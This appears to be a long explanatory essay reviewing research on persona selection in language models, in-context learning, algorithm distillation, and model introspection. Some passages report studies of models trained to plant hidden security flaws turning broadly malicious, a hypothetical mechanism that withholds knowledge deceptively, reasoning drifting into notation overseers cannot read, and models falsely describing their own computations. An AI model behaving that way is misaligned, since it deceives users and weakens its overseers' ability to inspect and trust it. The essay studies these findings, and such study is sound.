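Training a language model without pretraining would be difficult. If a correct solution consists of ten particular tokens from a vocabulary of 40,000, a network that chooses tokens at random will write it about once in 10⁴⁶ attempts. Han and colleagues propose starting with artificial tasks that use a small vocabulary and enlarging it as the network improves. They acknowledge that this would take a lot of computation, and that skill at artificial tasks may not carry over to ordinary language.

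If a network could learn to reason entirely from rewards, as AlphaZero learned Go, it might not be simulating anyone.

### Selecting a character

Current assistants begin as pretrained models, and post-training may mostly change which character they simulate. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), written for Anthropic, proposes that pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, people who use a chatbot are mainly dealing with that character, and its traits explain much of what the chatbot does.

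The model treats each training example as evidence about the Assistant. Suppose training makes the Assistant give response y to request x. If c is a possible character, Bayes' rule gives

P(c | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, c) · P(c)

This explains why models trained to insert security flaws into code without telling the user sometimes expressed a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. Suppose the Assistant has a 1% chance of being malicious and is otherwise careless, and that a malicious programmer would insert such a flaw 50% of the time and a careless one 5% of the time. A single example then raises the chance that the Assistant is malicious to about 9%. If the user had asked for the flaw, both kinds of programmer would probably comply, so the example would barely change the 1% estimate. In the experiments, adding such a request to the training prompts did prevent the change in unrelated conversations.

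We could object that this explanation would fit either outcome. It would predict no change if malicious programmers were no more likely than careless ones to insert these flaws, and we rarely know such probabilities in advance. The objection is weaker in other cases. A model trained to use outdated bird names began to answer as if it were living in the 19th century, and said that the United States had 38 states. It is hard to think of a common type of modern author who would do both.

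Marks and colleagues also draw on studies of what happens inside networks. In GPT-4o, the feature that most strongly controlled the harmful behaviour after such training was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Another study found a direction in several models' activations that separates the Assistant from other characters. The same direction exists in the corresponding base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. This is good evidence that post-training reuses representations of characters. However, reused representations may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make reuse look more common than it is.

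Some model behaviour does not look like that of any character. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed in its written reasoning, answered that the equation was incorrect, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues think the network failed to simulate a consistent Assistant, as an author may write a character badly. This may be right, but it makes the theory harder to test, since we could explain almost any strange output as a failed simulation.

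Post-training also affects text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing. In one experiment, a user tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 that they will ask for help with a harmless probability problem if a coin lands heads, and with poisoning a city's water if it lands tails. The user's next message breaks off just before giving the result of the toss, so the network has to complete the user's sentence. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, whereas the base model usually gave the two about equal probability. The post-trained network was therefore no longer simply predicting what a user would write. The Assistant's preferences may have affected how the network writes other characters, or the network may have acquired preferences of its own.

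Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an AI assistant's behaviour the Assistant character explains. The network might have no goals and just run the Assistant, as an operating system runs a program, or it might have goals of its own and only play the Assistant. In between, training might create a simple mechanism that selects which character to simulate.

They give an example of how such a mechanism could deceive people without any character telling a lie. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers then train it to be well informed but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to simulate Alice most of the time and switch to Bob when someone mentions those Olympics. Bob doesn't know the answer, but the network has the information and has learned to withhold it.

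The same problem could arise with reasoning. A reward for correct answers strengthens whatever produces them, whether or not the Assistant would do it. Marks and colleagues say it is unclear whether networks treat a chain of thought as the Assistant's thinking or as a calculation that helps produce the Assistant's reply. If it is the Assistant's thinking, it should stay readable, because the characters in the training text think in ordinary language. If it is only a calculation, heavy reinforcement learning might turn it into a notation that produces good answers but that people can't follow.

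They give two reasons to expect the character to remain important: post-training may add little new, and reusing a character is an easy way for a network to learn to behave as a helpful assistant. They admit the evidence for the first reason is mixed. One study found that language models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining data. Another found that small pretrained models trained on difficult chess puzzles seemed to learn to solve them from scratch.

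Both reasons may weaken as developers use more reinforcement learning. The networks that learned Go from random weights play to win without simulating any character, so rewards alone can produce goal-directed behaviour. A language model might develop something similar if its training rewarded it for work that no character in its data has done, such as directing hundreds of factories at once. The Assistant could also survive but change so much that it no longer resembled anyone in the training text. Marks and colleagues did not notice their account becoming less useful during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training, but they describe this as an impression and think the account could still become less useful.

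## Can a model with fixed weights imitate an agent that learns?

Post-training changes a model's weights, but they normally stay fixed once people are using the model. A simulated student can still improve during a conversation, because an explanation in the text affects what the model writes after it. This is called in-context learning, which means improving at a task by using the input, without any change to the weights. It is much less clear that a model with fixed weights could imitate a real student who keeps improving for twenty years and eventually proves things that no teacher knew.

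### A training step carried out by attention

In a small case, in-context learning can be the same calculation as ordinary training. Suppose the input gives two examples of an unknown rule, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and asks which number goes with 3. We could fit a rule of the form y = wx by gradient descent, using half the summed squared error as the loss:

L(w) = ½ Σᵢ (w xᵢ − yᵢ)²

The gradient is Σᵢ (w xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ. If w starts at 0, this is −(2 × 1 + 4 × 2), or −10. One step of size 0.1 raises w to 1, so the prediction for an input of 3 is 3.

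An attention head can reach the same number without storing w anywhere. It compares the current position with each earlier one and adds up information from the earlier positions according to how well they match. Linear attention, a simplified form that leaves out the softmax, can measure the match by multiplying the two inputs. The input 3 matches the first example with a strength of 3 × 1 = 3 and the second with a strength of 3 × 2 = 6. The head multiplies each example's output by its strength, adds the results and scales the sum by the step size:

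0.1 × (3 × 2 + 6 × 4) = 3

The two methods always agree here, because they multiply the same numbers in a different order.

The right answer is 6, so one step is not enough. A second layer can take another step if the first has also replaced each example's output with the remaining error, which is 1 for the first example and 2 for the second. Attention then adds 0.1 × (3 × 1 + 6 × 2) = 1.5, which brings the prediction to 4.5. Each layer halves the remaining error, so ten layers would reach about 5.994. A step size of 0.2 would reach 6 in one step, and training can find a step size that suits the training problems. But when a problem needs many steps in sequence, the number of layers limits how many the network can take in one pass.

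Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues set out this construction in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022). They also trained small linear-attention networks on many such problems and found that a single trained layer made nearly the same predictions as one step of gradient descent. In 2023, von Oswald and colleagues reported similar behaviour in transformers trained only to predict the next item in sequences generated by simple rules. Early layers paired each item with the next, which turned the sequence into a set of examples, and later layers fitted a rule to those examples.

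Shen, Mishra and Khashabi objected in 2023 that this does not show how real language models learn from examples. The earlier experiments had trained networks specifically to learn in context, whereas language models pick up the ability from ordinary text. The weights in the construction also do not resemble those of a real model. When Shen and colleagues tested LLaMA-7B, putting examples in the prompt changed its predictions differently from training it on the same examples. Reordering the examples in a prompt can also change GPT-3's accuracy considerably, as janus noted, whereas swapping our two examples leaves the sum above unchanged.

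So attention can carry out a learning step, but we don't know whether language models use this one. More recent theory covers learners that choose what they see next, such as an agent that runs code and reads the error message. In *Agentic In-Context Learning*, Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) describe such a learner by its state, a rule for updating the state after each result, and a rule for choosing the next action. They prove that, under certain assumptions, some transformer with fixed weights can approximate the learner's choices over H turns as closely as we like, using a number of layers that grows at most in proportion to H.

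The proof gives a sufficient number of layers, but a better-designed network might need far fewer. Wu and colleagues also trained transformers to copy three learning algorithms, and the networks learned to carry them out.

### Copying agents while they learn

Most imitation learning copies agents that have already mastered their task. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, copied agents that were still learning. The researchers, all at DeepMind, ran reinforcement-learning algorithms on many separate tasks and saved every observation, action and reward. They then trained a transformer to predict the agents' actions, with the loss

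L(θ) = −Σ log P_θ(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, oₜ)

Here aₜ is the action an agent took at time t, oₜ is what it observed then, and hₜ₋₁ is everything that happened before. The sum runs over all times and tasks. This is the pretraining loss with actions in place of words. Because the agents improved over time, a network given several of an agent's earlier attempts will be more accurate if it predicts that the next one will be somewhat better.

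One of the test environments, Dark Room, is a 9 × 9 grid with a goal on one square. The agent knows its own position but can't see the goal, and gets a reward for reaching it. After 20 steps it returns to the centre for another attempt, and the goal stays in place. Laskin and colleagues ran the trained transformer on new goals without changing its weights. It improved from one attempt to the next, and needed less experience to do so than the algorithm it had copied. A transformer trained only on experts' attempts did badly.

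*Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper*, a LessWrong post, gives a simpler explanation for this result than that the network has learned how to learn. The tasks in Dark Room differ only in which of the 81 squares holds the goal. Once an attempt has earned a reward, the record shows where the goal is, so an agent can do well by wandering until it finds a reward and then going back to that square in later attempts. No square is more than eight steps from the centre, so a 20-step attempt leaves plenty of time to reach the goal.

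The same explanation applies to the transformer that copied experts. The experts always reached the goal, so its training data contained no failed attempts, and it could not learn what to do after one. If a transformer trained on Dark Room had then learned a different kind of task, such as collecting keys to unlock boxes, the post's author would have considered that strong evidence of a general learning algorithm. Laskin and colleagues did use an environment with an invisible key and door, which can be arranged in 81 × 81 = 6,561 ways, but one successful attempt there also reveals both positions.

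Another of their experiments is harder to explain this way. The agent had 100 turns to choose among ten slot machines. The rewards were mostly on odd-numbered machines in training and mostly on even-numbered ones in the test. A network that had only learned where rewards tend to be would have kept trying the odd machines. The transformer handled the switch better than networks trained directly by reinforcement learning to adapt from context. It had been trained to imitate an algorithm that favours machines that have paid well or have seldom been tried, and it had probably learned at least part of that rule.

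Still, such a learner has very little to remember. Its state, in Wu and colleagues' terms, could be the number of plays and the average payout for each of the ten machines. In Dark Room, the state could be little more than a list of the squares already visited, plus the goal's position once the agent has found it.

The transformer's learning faster than its teacher doesn't prove much either. In the discussion under his post on continual learning, Byrnes compares it to someone who watches a friend take an hour and twenty attempts to beat a video game boss, then beats it in two attempts with the same strategy. That person has learned how to beat the boss, which is different from learning how to learn. He proposes a better test, in which researchers cut off the training record well before the teacher reaches its best play and check whether the imitator keeps improving past that point.

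A commenter thought that one later paper had already shown this. Byrnes suggested that the imitator had probably trained on much more of the teacher's record than the paper's graph displayed, and the commenter agreed that he had misread it. He also mentioned a model that trained only on artificially generated decision problems and then adapted to standard test tasks. If his description is right, this result would address the complaint that the new tasks were too much like the old ones. But by his account the model did not outperform agents trained separately on each task, so it does not meet Byrnes's test.

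Research on the method continues, and *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still includes Dark Room among its test tasks. *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (2026) deals with a limit on how much experience the network can use. Practical versions discard the oldest interactions when the context is full, which harms performance when those interactions still matter. A human learner keeps the skill she gained from her early exercises even after forgetting most of them, but a network with fixed weights has only what remains in its context.

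### Byrnes's Atari learner

Byrnes argues that imitation fails when the learner has a lot to learn. His example is a deep Q network, a neural network that estimates how much reward each possible action will bring. DeepMind used one in 2013 to play Atari games. A deep Q network starts with random weights, and training adjusts them as it plays so that its estimates become more accurate.

Suppose that a transformer is trained to predict the moves of a deep Q network during its first million steps of learning to play Breakout, starting from random play. We then freeze the transformer's weights and let it continue playing for another ten million steps. A real learner can keep improving until it uses strategies that never appeared in the first million steps, but Byrnes thinks the transformer would not.

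His explanation compares two imitators. An ideal one with unlimited computing power could use Solomonoff induction, which considers every possible program and weighs each by its simplicity and by how well it predicted the record. With enough data, it would settle on the deep Q network itself, including the rule that changes its weights, so it would keep learning. A transformer is limited to the computations that some setting of its own weights can perform in a forward pass, and training selects whichever of these comes closest to the teacher. With its weights now fixed, it has to use its activations alone to reproduce the effects of another network's weights changing over millions of steps.

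Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm will know after millions of steps is to run all of those steps. He accepts, citing von Oswald and colleagues, that in-context learning can imitate a few changes to the weights. A model might therefore keep up with people for a minute, since people can't learn much in that time either. He expects the model to fall behind over years, when people can build a new field of knowledge in which each idea depends on earlier ones.

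Byrnes makes the same point about an ordinary person, Joe. A language model may be able to imitate Joe as he is today, and Joe after a month of studying introductory category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics. Byrnes doubts that it can imitate the learning that takes Joe from one to the other, at least in a way that would also work if Joe spent years developing a field absent from the training data.

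This asymmetry is easier to see if we think of the model as a simulator. Many people who know introductory category theory have written about it, so a model can simulate the later Joe using what is already in its weights. It switches to a different character, as the chess predictor did when it inferred that the player was an expert. But if Joe spends years on an unknown field, no one has written with the knowledge he would have by then, so the model would have to work out what he discovered.

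Byrnes's argument is strongest if the million steps have no shortcut, because a model doesn't always need as many steps as its teacher. An algorithm might need thousands of attempts to learn a route through Dark Room, while a transformer that has learned how such rooms work can find the same route after one reward. In our regression example, one layer with a better step size matched ten layers. Training can produce such shortcuts when the data include many similar problems. Training data are much less useful for a problem in a subject that nobody has studied, which is the case Byrnes cares about.

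The difficulty comes more from the fixed weights than from imitation. One commenter observed that a transformer with D layers can take at most about D gradient steps in one forward pass, whether it was trained by imitation or by rewards. Byrnes told another reader that he also thinks the problem is not limited to imitation, and that he doubts reinforcement learning could teach a network with fixed weights to learn in the open-ended way he has in mind.

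He says his argument does not imply that language models are stupid or that they could never grow into superintelligence. He takes no position in the post on how much current assistants, which have been trained with reinforcement learning, still depend on imitation. He also leaves open whether some other system could give a language model real continual learning, meaning lasting growth in knowledge and skill that builds on earlier gains.

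### Textbooks and notes

A model with fixed weights could store what it learns in the text it writes. Byrnes says his argument still holds if the model reasons in writing over 10,000 forward passes instead of using just one. This seems too strong, since Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can simulate any computer if it can write enough tokens. It could therefore carry out every update of the deep Q network in writing.

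Byrnes grants this but considers it unrealistic, and the number of tokens required supports his view. Suppose the deep Q network has a million weights, and the transformer writes each weight as a single token after every update. A million updates would take a trillion tokens. The transformer would also be like a clerk who follows instructions without knowing what the numbers are for. Written reasoning is useful only if it records what the model has learned in a much shorter form.

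Byrnes doubts that a model with fixed weights can imitate an agent that learns, and offers another thought experiment. Suppose we remove linear algebra and everything that depends on it from a language model's training data, then put several linear algebra textbooks in the model's context. He predicts that the model could not answer tricky questions that go beyond the books. Almost every sentence in a textbook explains one unfamiliar idea through others, such as matrices, rank and eigenvectors. The network has to make sense of these ideas within one forward pass before it can write a useful token. The next pass uses the same weights and the same context, with one more token at the end.

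A human student with the same books would also start out confused. But her brain changes as she studies, so after a few weeks she can understand a sentence that meant nothing to her before. Byrnes adds that if she could send her notes back to her earlier self, they would not help much, because her earlier self would still need weeks of study to understand them.

The commenter who defended written reasoning replied that a model might learn to write better notes for itself. It could explain a matrix in words that its early layers can interpret quickly, so that later passes could start from that explanation instead of the textbook. Reinforcement learning could reward explanations that work and teach the model to look for another when one fails. He agreed that current models are bad at this and that the process might be very inefficient. Byrnes answered that such an explanation would just be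 another page of textbook, and that no text could explain eigenvectors in a single pass to a model that had never been trained on linear algebra.

In long division, a written remainder helps the next pass because the model already knows what a remainder is. Byrnes and his critic disagree about notes that use concepts the model hasn't learned. If it hasn't learned linear algebra, the note "this matrix has rank 2" helps only if it can work out what "rank" means from the rest of the text, in the layers before it needs the result. Byrnes assumes that this takes more consecutive steps than a network has. That may well be true for a whole branch of mathematics but not for a single new definition, and neither he nor his critic estimated how many layers a new concept requires. Training a model without linear algebra would test the claim, but Byrnes said that nobody had done it.

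Ordinary notes work well enough to be useful. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes software projects in which each new copy of the model Claude starts by reading a short file of notes, which points to longer documents it can search. The essay's author suspects that the method falls short because current models are not very good at writing or using such notes. To write them well, a model has to work out what it knows that a new copy would not, which parts will be useful later, and how to state them briefly.

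Byrnes would say that these notes hold information, such as where a program keeps its settings, and that the knowledge needed to use that information is already in the weights. One of his readers pointed out that models can now complete programming tasks that take a person eight hours, and that such tasks usually involve learning an unfamiliar program. Byrnes replied that a human would be learning, but that someone who had read two billion lines of code could do such tasks by combining familiar ideas. This makes his position hard to test with everyday work, because almost any success could count as a new combination of old knowledge. The model trained without linear algebra would be a clearer test, because we would know which ideas its training data lacked.

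### Bayesian learning and changing the weights

Another reader started from the conjectures that gradient descent and in-context learning both approximate Bayesian learning. If both do, anyone who claims that only one of them can learn a new field needs to explain why.

Byrnes answered that Bayesian inference can't do better than the hypotheses it starts with. The chess predictor from the earlier example had this limit because none of its hypotheses described a player better than the experts.

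We could add the hypothesis that the player improves with every game. The predictor might then expect good moves 91% of the time in the next game and 92% in the one after. But to continue the record convincingly, it also has to find the moves the improved player would make. This is harder than predicting the improvement, because even a correct forecast of the player's rating doesn't determine what those moves are.

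The reader suggested that in-context learning might work well for ideas close to what the model already knows and fail for distant ones. Developers could then reach the distant ideas in stages, by repeatedly turning what the model learns from its context into new training data. Several methods now write the contents of a model's context into its weights. Byrnes does not rule out this staged approach, but it would change the model's weights, so it would not be a fixed network imitating a learner. He also doubts that a closed group of language models could invent useful new concepts and get them into their own weights, though he did not argue the point in detail.

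Someone who had long argued that in-context learning is not enough told Byrnes that this view had made his own predictions about AI worse. He now leaned slightly towards thinking that occasionally training a model on its own reasoning would be enough, and he saw no reason in principle why a system could not learn by imitation to run a learning algorithm.

Their exchange narrowed the disagreement. If the imitator had weights it could change during use, and a family of possible rules for changing them, it could learn which rule a teacher follows by watching the teacher. Byrnes agreed that this would be possible in principle. Imitation would select the learning algorithm, which would then do the later learning by changing the weights.

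### The process of discovery and its results

Byrnes asks what a model can learn while it is running. A related dispute is whether pretraining gives a model the ability to form new ideas, or only the ideas that people have already formed. Tsvi argues for the second view in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate from 2025 with Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, about how soon AI might match people's general abilities.

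Tsvi distinguishes between coming up with an idea and copying it. A child, he says, mostly works out for herself what a chair is and then attaches the word "chair" to that idea. An idea can be someone's own in this sense even if other people had it first. He thinks language models get their ideas by copying, and that when we ask whether AI is becoming generally intelligent, we should be asking about its ability to come up with ideas itself.

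Tsvi argues that "the discovery process isn't trained," in response to the objection that the training text might contain the process of discovery as well as its results. A few mathematicians, such as Pólya and Hadamard, wrote about how they think, but most publish only a cleaned-up result. They couldn't record the whole process even if they tried, because people don't have access to much of what happens in their own brains.

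Demski agreed that models do worse on new problems. One model explained category theory to him as well as an interactive textbook would, but did worse when he asked it to apply the ideas in a slightly unusual way. He compared this to a student who has memorised the book without doing the exercises. When he asked for a proof of a new theorem, the model tended to assume what it was supposed to prove. He suspected this was partly because training rewards models for giving users what they ask for, even when they should admit that they have no proof. These were his impressions of models up to 2025 and are weak evidence about what newer ones can do.

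He nevertheless thought that models could achieve a lot without originating ideas as people do. A model that knew everything people have written, and could combine it step by step, might reach all the conclusions that follow from existing knowledge. Demski calls these conclusions the deductive closure of human knowledge. He also describes an inductive closure, which adds the general rules that the known facts suggest, then whatever follows from those rules, and so on.

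He cites research by Treutlein and colleagues as evidence that models can take the inductive kind of step. They trained language models on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, and the models could sometimes write the function's code, which had not appeared in their training data. For example, a model trained on examples in which f turns 1 into 3, 2 into 5 and 3 into 7 might write code that doubles a number and adds 1.

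Tsvi replied that this shows a model attaching a label to an idea it already has. In our example, the model already knew about doubling and adding, and only had to find out that they describe f. Demski regards it as a weak form of the ability to learn new concepts, which larger models and better training could strengthen. The experiment can't settle which of them is right, because they disagree about whether finding a familiar rule is a first step toward learning new concepts or a different activity. Evidence against Tsvi's view would have to come from a model that formed a concept it couldn't have assembled so directly from familiar ones.

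His argument from missing text also proves less than he needs. Gradient descent can build a computation that no author wrote down, provided that it improves the predictions. Learning from examples is one such computation. Von Oswald and colleagues trained networks only to predict numbers, with no description of gradient descent, yet the networks learned to carry out something very close to it. That process takes a few steps, each of which improves the prediction. A mathematician, by contrast, may spend years on ideas that lead nowhere before one works, so a network that had learned only part of her method might predict her published proof no better than before.

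## Can a model reason about its own reasoning?

A mathematician working on a new idea has to notice when an argument has gone wrong and judge whether the approach is worth continuing. A language model can write "wait, that can't be right" just by predicting text. To find out whether it is doing more than that, we need to distinguish three abilities: correcting an error in text it has already written, judging how likely its answer is to be right, and reporting what its network computed.

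Correcting a written error takes the least self-knowledge, because the model can read its own text as it would read anyone else's. We could test this by inserting mistakes at random places in its written reasoning. A model that checks its work should flag only the altered lines, whereas one that only imitates a careful writer would write "wait" about as often after a correct line as after an altered one.

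We can test a model's confidence with questions that are easier for people than for the model, or the reverse. People are usually right to be confident when they add a short list of numbers. A model that often got such sums wrong, but was confident because people are, would be imitating human confidence.

A report about the network's computation is the hardest to test, because we need independent evidence of what the network did. We also need to change the computation without changing the text, and see whether the report changes too.

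### Checking answers and judging confidence

A model can be good at finding its mistakes and still score lower after reviewing its answers. Suppose it gets 70 of 100 problems right, and we ask it to review every answer without telling it which are wrong. If it fixes 12 of the 30 wrong answers and spoils 7 of the 70 right ones, its score rises to 75. If it spoils 14, its score falls to 68, although it fixed 40% of its mistakes. An experimenter who asks for a review only when the answer is wrong would see the 12 gains and none of the losses, but would also be giving the model outside feedback.

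In Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, asking models to check their own work did not fully undo the harm from earlier mistakes. The reasoning models that avoided this harm did so without correcting the mistakes.

A base model's confidence is easy to misread. Suppose 70% of students who write posts like our confused student's go on to write 2/5. A perfect predictor would then give 2/5 a probability of 70%. That probability is well calibrated as a forecast of the text, but it doesn't measure whether the sum is right. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua et al., 2024) points out that good calibration on the next token does not imply that a base model can tell whether it knows an answer before giving it.

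They also review experiments in which models predicted whether they would answer a factual question correctly. Several found some evidence that this ability carried over to questions unlike those in training. One, by Kadavath and colleagues in 2022, also compared a model's predictions about itself with another model's predictions about it. The results were mixed but generally favoured self-prediction. Those models were about as capable as GPT-3, so the experiment is a poor guide to current models.

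In an example from Lindsey and colleagues, post-training changed how a model responds when it doesn't know the answer. Without the usual chat format, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". As the Assistant, it replied that it could not find a definitive record of a sports figure with that name. The researchers also report signs of simple circuits that track what the model knows.

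It is easy to see how rewards could produce such circuits. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. If the network would be right with probability p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

so it should answer only when p is above 1/2. Here p depends on what this particular network knows, and another network with different gaps would earn different rewards for the same reply. The pretraining loss has no such term, because the author's knowledge determined whether the text gives an answer.

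### How Claude added 36 and 59

The addition example shows what can happen when training does not compare a report with the network's computation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one group of features estimated the sum by combining a number near 36 with one near 60, which gave a result near 92. Another group computed the sum's last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. The only number within five of 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two groups together determined the answer without carrying.

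When asked how it got 95, the model described the method taught in school, carrying the 1. That method is correct for the sum, but Lindsey and colleagues also traced the answer 95 in this conversation and found the same features as before.

Next-token training would teach a network to explain addition as carrying, whatever method the network used. Suppose one network carries digits and another combines an estimate of the sum with its last digit, and both always get the right answer. People who explain an addition usually describe carrying, so training rewards both networks for predicting "carried the 1". If the second network output a description of its own method, its loss would be higher. Both networks would therefore learn the same explanation in the same way, though it would be true only of the first.

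The explanation is false, but it is a good prediction of how a person would explain adding the numbers. Lindsey and colleagues likewise say that the model learns to explain by simulating the explanations in its training data, which is a different process from how it learns to add.

### Predicting one's own answers

Binder and colleagues tested whether models know things about themselves that their training data could not supply. For example, they asked a model what the second letter of its completion would be if it had to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The model had to reply immediately, without writing out the completion.

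Before any training on this task, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. On new kinds of prompts, Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly only 31.8% of the time. Similarly, GPT-4o was right about itself 49.4% of the time, and Llama was right about GPT-4o 36.6% of the time. More examples did not close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

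The models also became better at predicting their own probabilities. Suppose a model asked for an animal answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. It should then predict "a" as the second letter 70% of the time and "e" 30%. On the animal task, self-prediction training reduced Llama's average error on such probabilities from 23.0 points to 8.7, whereas training on another model's behaviour reduced it only to 21.3. The training examples had shown only the most likely answer, not these probabilities.

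*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song et al., 2025) objects that a model's advantage at predicting itself may come from differences between the models. A model might find its own habits easier to learn because they suit the way it already processes text. Another experiment by Binder and colleagues partly addresses this objection. They trained a GPT-4o that had already learned to predict itself on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to ordinary prompts, with no questions about hypothetical behaviour. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

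Binder and colleagues suggest that the network simulates its own answer in the middle layers and then works out the letter, much as it can get from Dallas to Texas to Austin. This would be like a person imagining hearing a joke to find out whether they would laugh. The person has access to their reaction that other people lack, but need not know what causes it. The models' failures fit this explanation. They did no better than simple guessing when asked to name the main character in a story they would write, and a network can't write a whole story inside one forward pass.

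Models also had no advantage in predicting whether they would change their own answers under pressure, such as when a user asks "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%. We therefore can't assume that a model has found a mistake when it changes its answer after such a question.

*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own behaviour without special training, although performance did not simply carry over between models or tasks. This would answer the objection that Binder and colleagues had to train models to do this, but a model that can predict its own answer cannot necessarily identify how it reached that answer.

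### Inserting a concept into the network

A more direct test is to change a model's activations and ask whether it notices. Lindsey (2026) did this with Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To get a vector for "bread", he recorded a model's activations after a request to talk about bread and subtracted the average activations for other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, added the vector to its activations, and asked whether it detected a thought and what it was about.

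At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials. It never claimed to detect one in 100 trials without an injection. A model injected with the concept of bread tends to write "bread" whether or not it notices the injection, so Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model reported a thought before mentioning the concept. In one reply that would not count, the model denied noticing anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence, and then remarked that this was odd, which it could have learned by reading its own text.

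In another test, Lindsey inserted "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply where it made no sense. Asked about it afterwards, the model called the word an accident. But when he also added the vector for "bread" to the model's activations from before the word, the model accepted the word as intended. This suggests that the model used its earlier activations as well as the text to answer, and that its report of an intention can be wrong when someone has tampered with those activations.

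In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the main test on two large open models with 821 concepts. The table shows their results at the best layer for each measure, averaged over injection strengths.

| Model | Noticed an injection | Named the concept | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

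When Qwen detected an injection but misidentified the concept, it answered "apple" 74.8% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without identifying it, and then guess the concept. Lindsey's results with random vectors also suggest this, since Opus 4.1 sometimes reported a thought even when the vector represented no concept.

Seeing no false alarms in so few trials is weak evidence that they are rare. A model with a true false-alarm rate of 5% would still produce none in 30 trials about 21% of the time. Injections can also make a model more likely to agree with strange claims. At one of the best settings, an injected Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. These rates were lower than the rate for the question about its own thoughts, so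 a tendency to say yes explains some of the effect but probably not all.

### What training adds

Base models do badly at this test. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that the base version of Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect a thought in 42.3% of trials without an injection and about 40% of trials with one. We might expect this from a simulator, because a conversation in which a researcher asks an AI about an injected thought can plausibly continue with either answer, and nothing in the text shows whether an injection took place.

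The base version of OLMo-3.1-32B, a model from another developer, showed a similar pattern, and training on example answers did not fix it. At one setting, the model claimed to detect a thought 11.5 percentage points more often without an injection than with one. After preference training, which makes a preferred reply more likely relative to a rejected one, it began to distinguish the two cases, claiming to detect a thought 9.8 points more often with an injection than without one.

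Macar and colleagues traced the ability in the post-trained Gemma to two kinds of features. The first kind responds to unusual activations in many directions and suppresses the second, later kind, which otherwise leads the model to answer no. When the researchers removed a direction associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. Post-training had apparently also taught the model to deny having thoughts, which hid some of what it could detect.

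Rubin, Timmel and colleagues show in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) that a base model can do much better when it doesn't have to answer yes or no. They gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, added a vector to its activations on one of them, and asked which one it was. The base model was right 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. This required a vector four times as large as a typical activation, added at the first layer. When they added the vector at layer 6, accuracy fell to 37.7%.

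They also trained a simple linear classifier to identify the altered sentence from the activations at the end of the prompt. Early in pretraining, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time, while the model itself was still guessing. Even on a network with random weights, it was right 37.2% of the time. Because such a disturbance is easy to detect in the activations, a model could report it without being able to inspect the rest of its computation.

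### Is noticing a disturbance introspection?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (*Can LLMs Introspect?*, 2026) set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. A model's report has to depend on internal states that nobody could work out from the input, and the network has to represent something about those states, such as that one of them is abnormal. They give the example of a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The program could be very accurate without monitoring its own state in any interesting sense.

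Singh and colleagues then added a condition to Lindsey's test. In some trials they left the activations unchanged and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injected thought in these trials. When the models were given a separate answer option for a manipulated prompt, Llama still performed near chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues infer that the models may be responding to anything unusual.

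This is a good reason not to read much into success on the original test, but the failure is hard to interpret. The instruction to be obsessed was in the prompt, so a model could have answered correctly just by reading it. A model that misses it may have trouble with the task for reasons unrelated to introspection. The 2026 paper *Did I See It or Think It?* found a clearer separation in Gemma 3 27B, which also processes images. In 34.7% of trials, the model detected and named an injected concept without also claiming to see it in the image. Its false-alarm rate was 0.3% over 972 trials.

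Developers can also train models to detect these disturbances. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) cites a method that reached high accuracy on new concepts with no false alarms on unaltered runs. Singh and colleagues warn that such training may install a detector for only this kind of disturbance. A model with that detector could still say it had carried the 1 in a sum when it had computed the answer another way.

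### Which computations can a model put into words?

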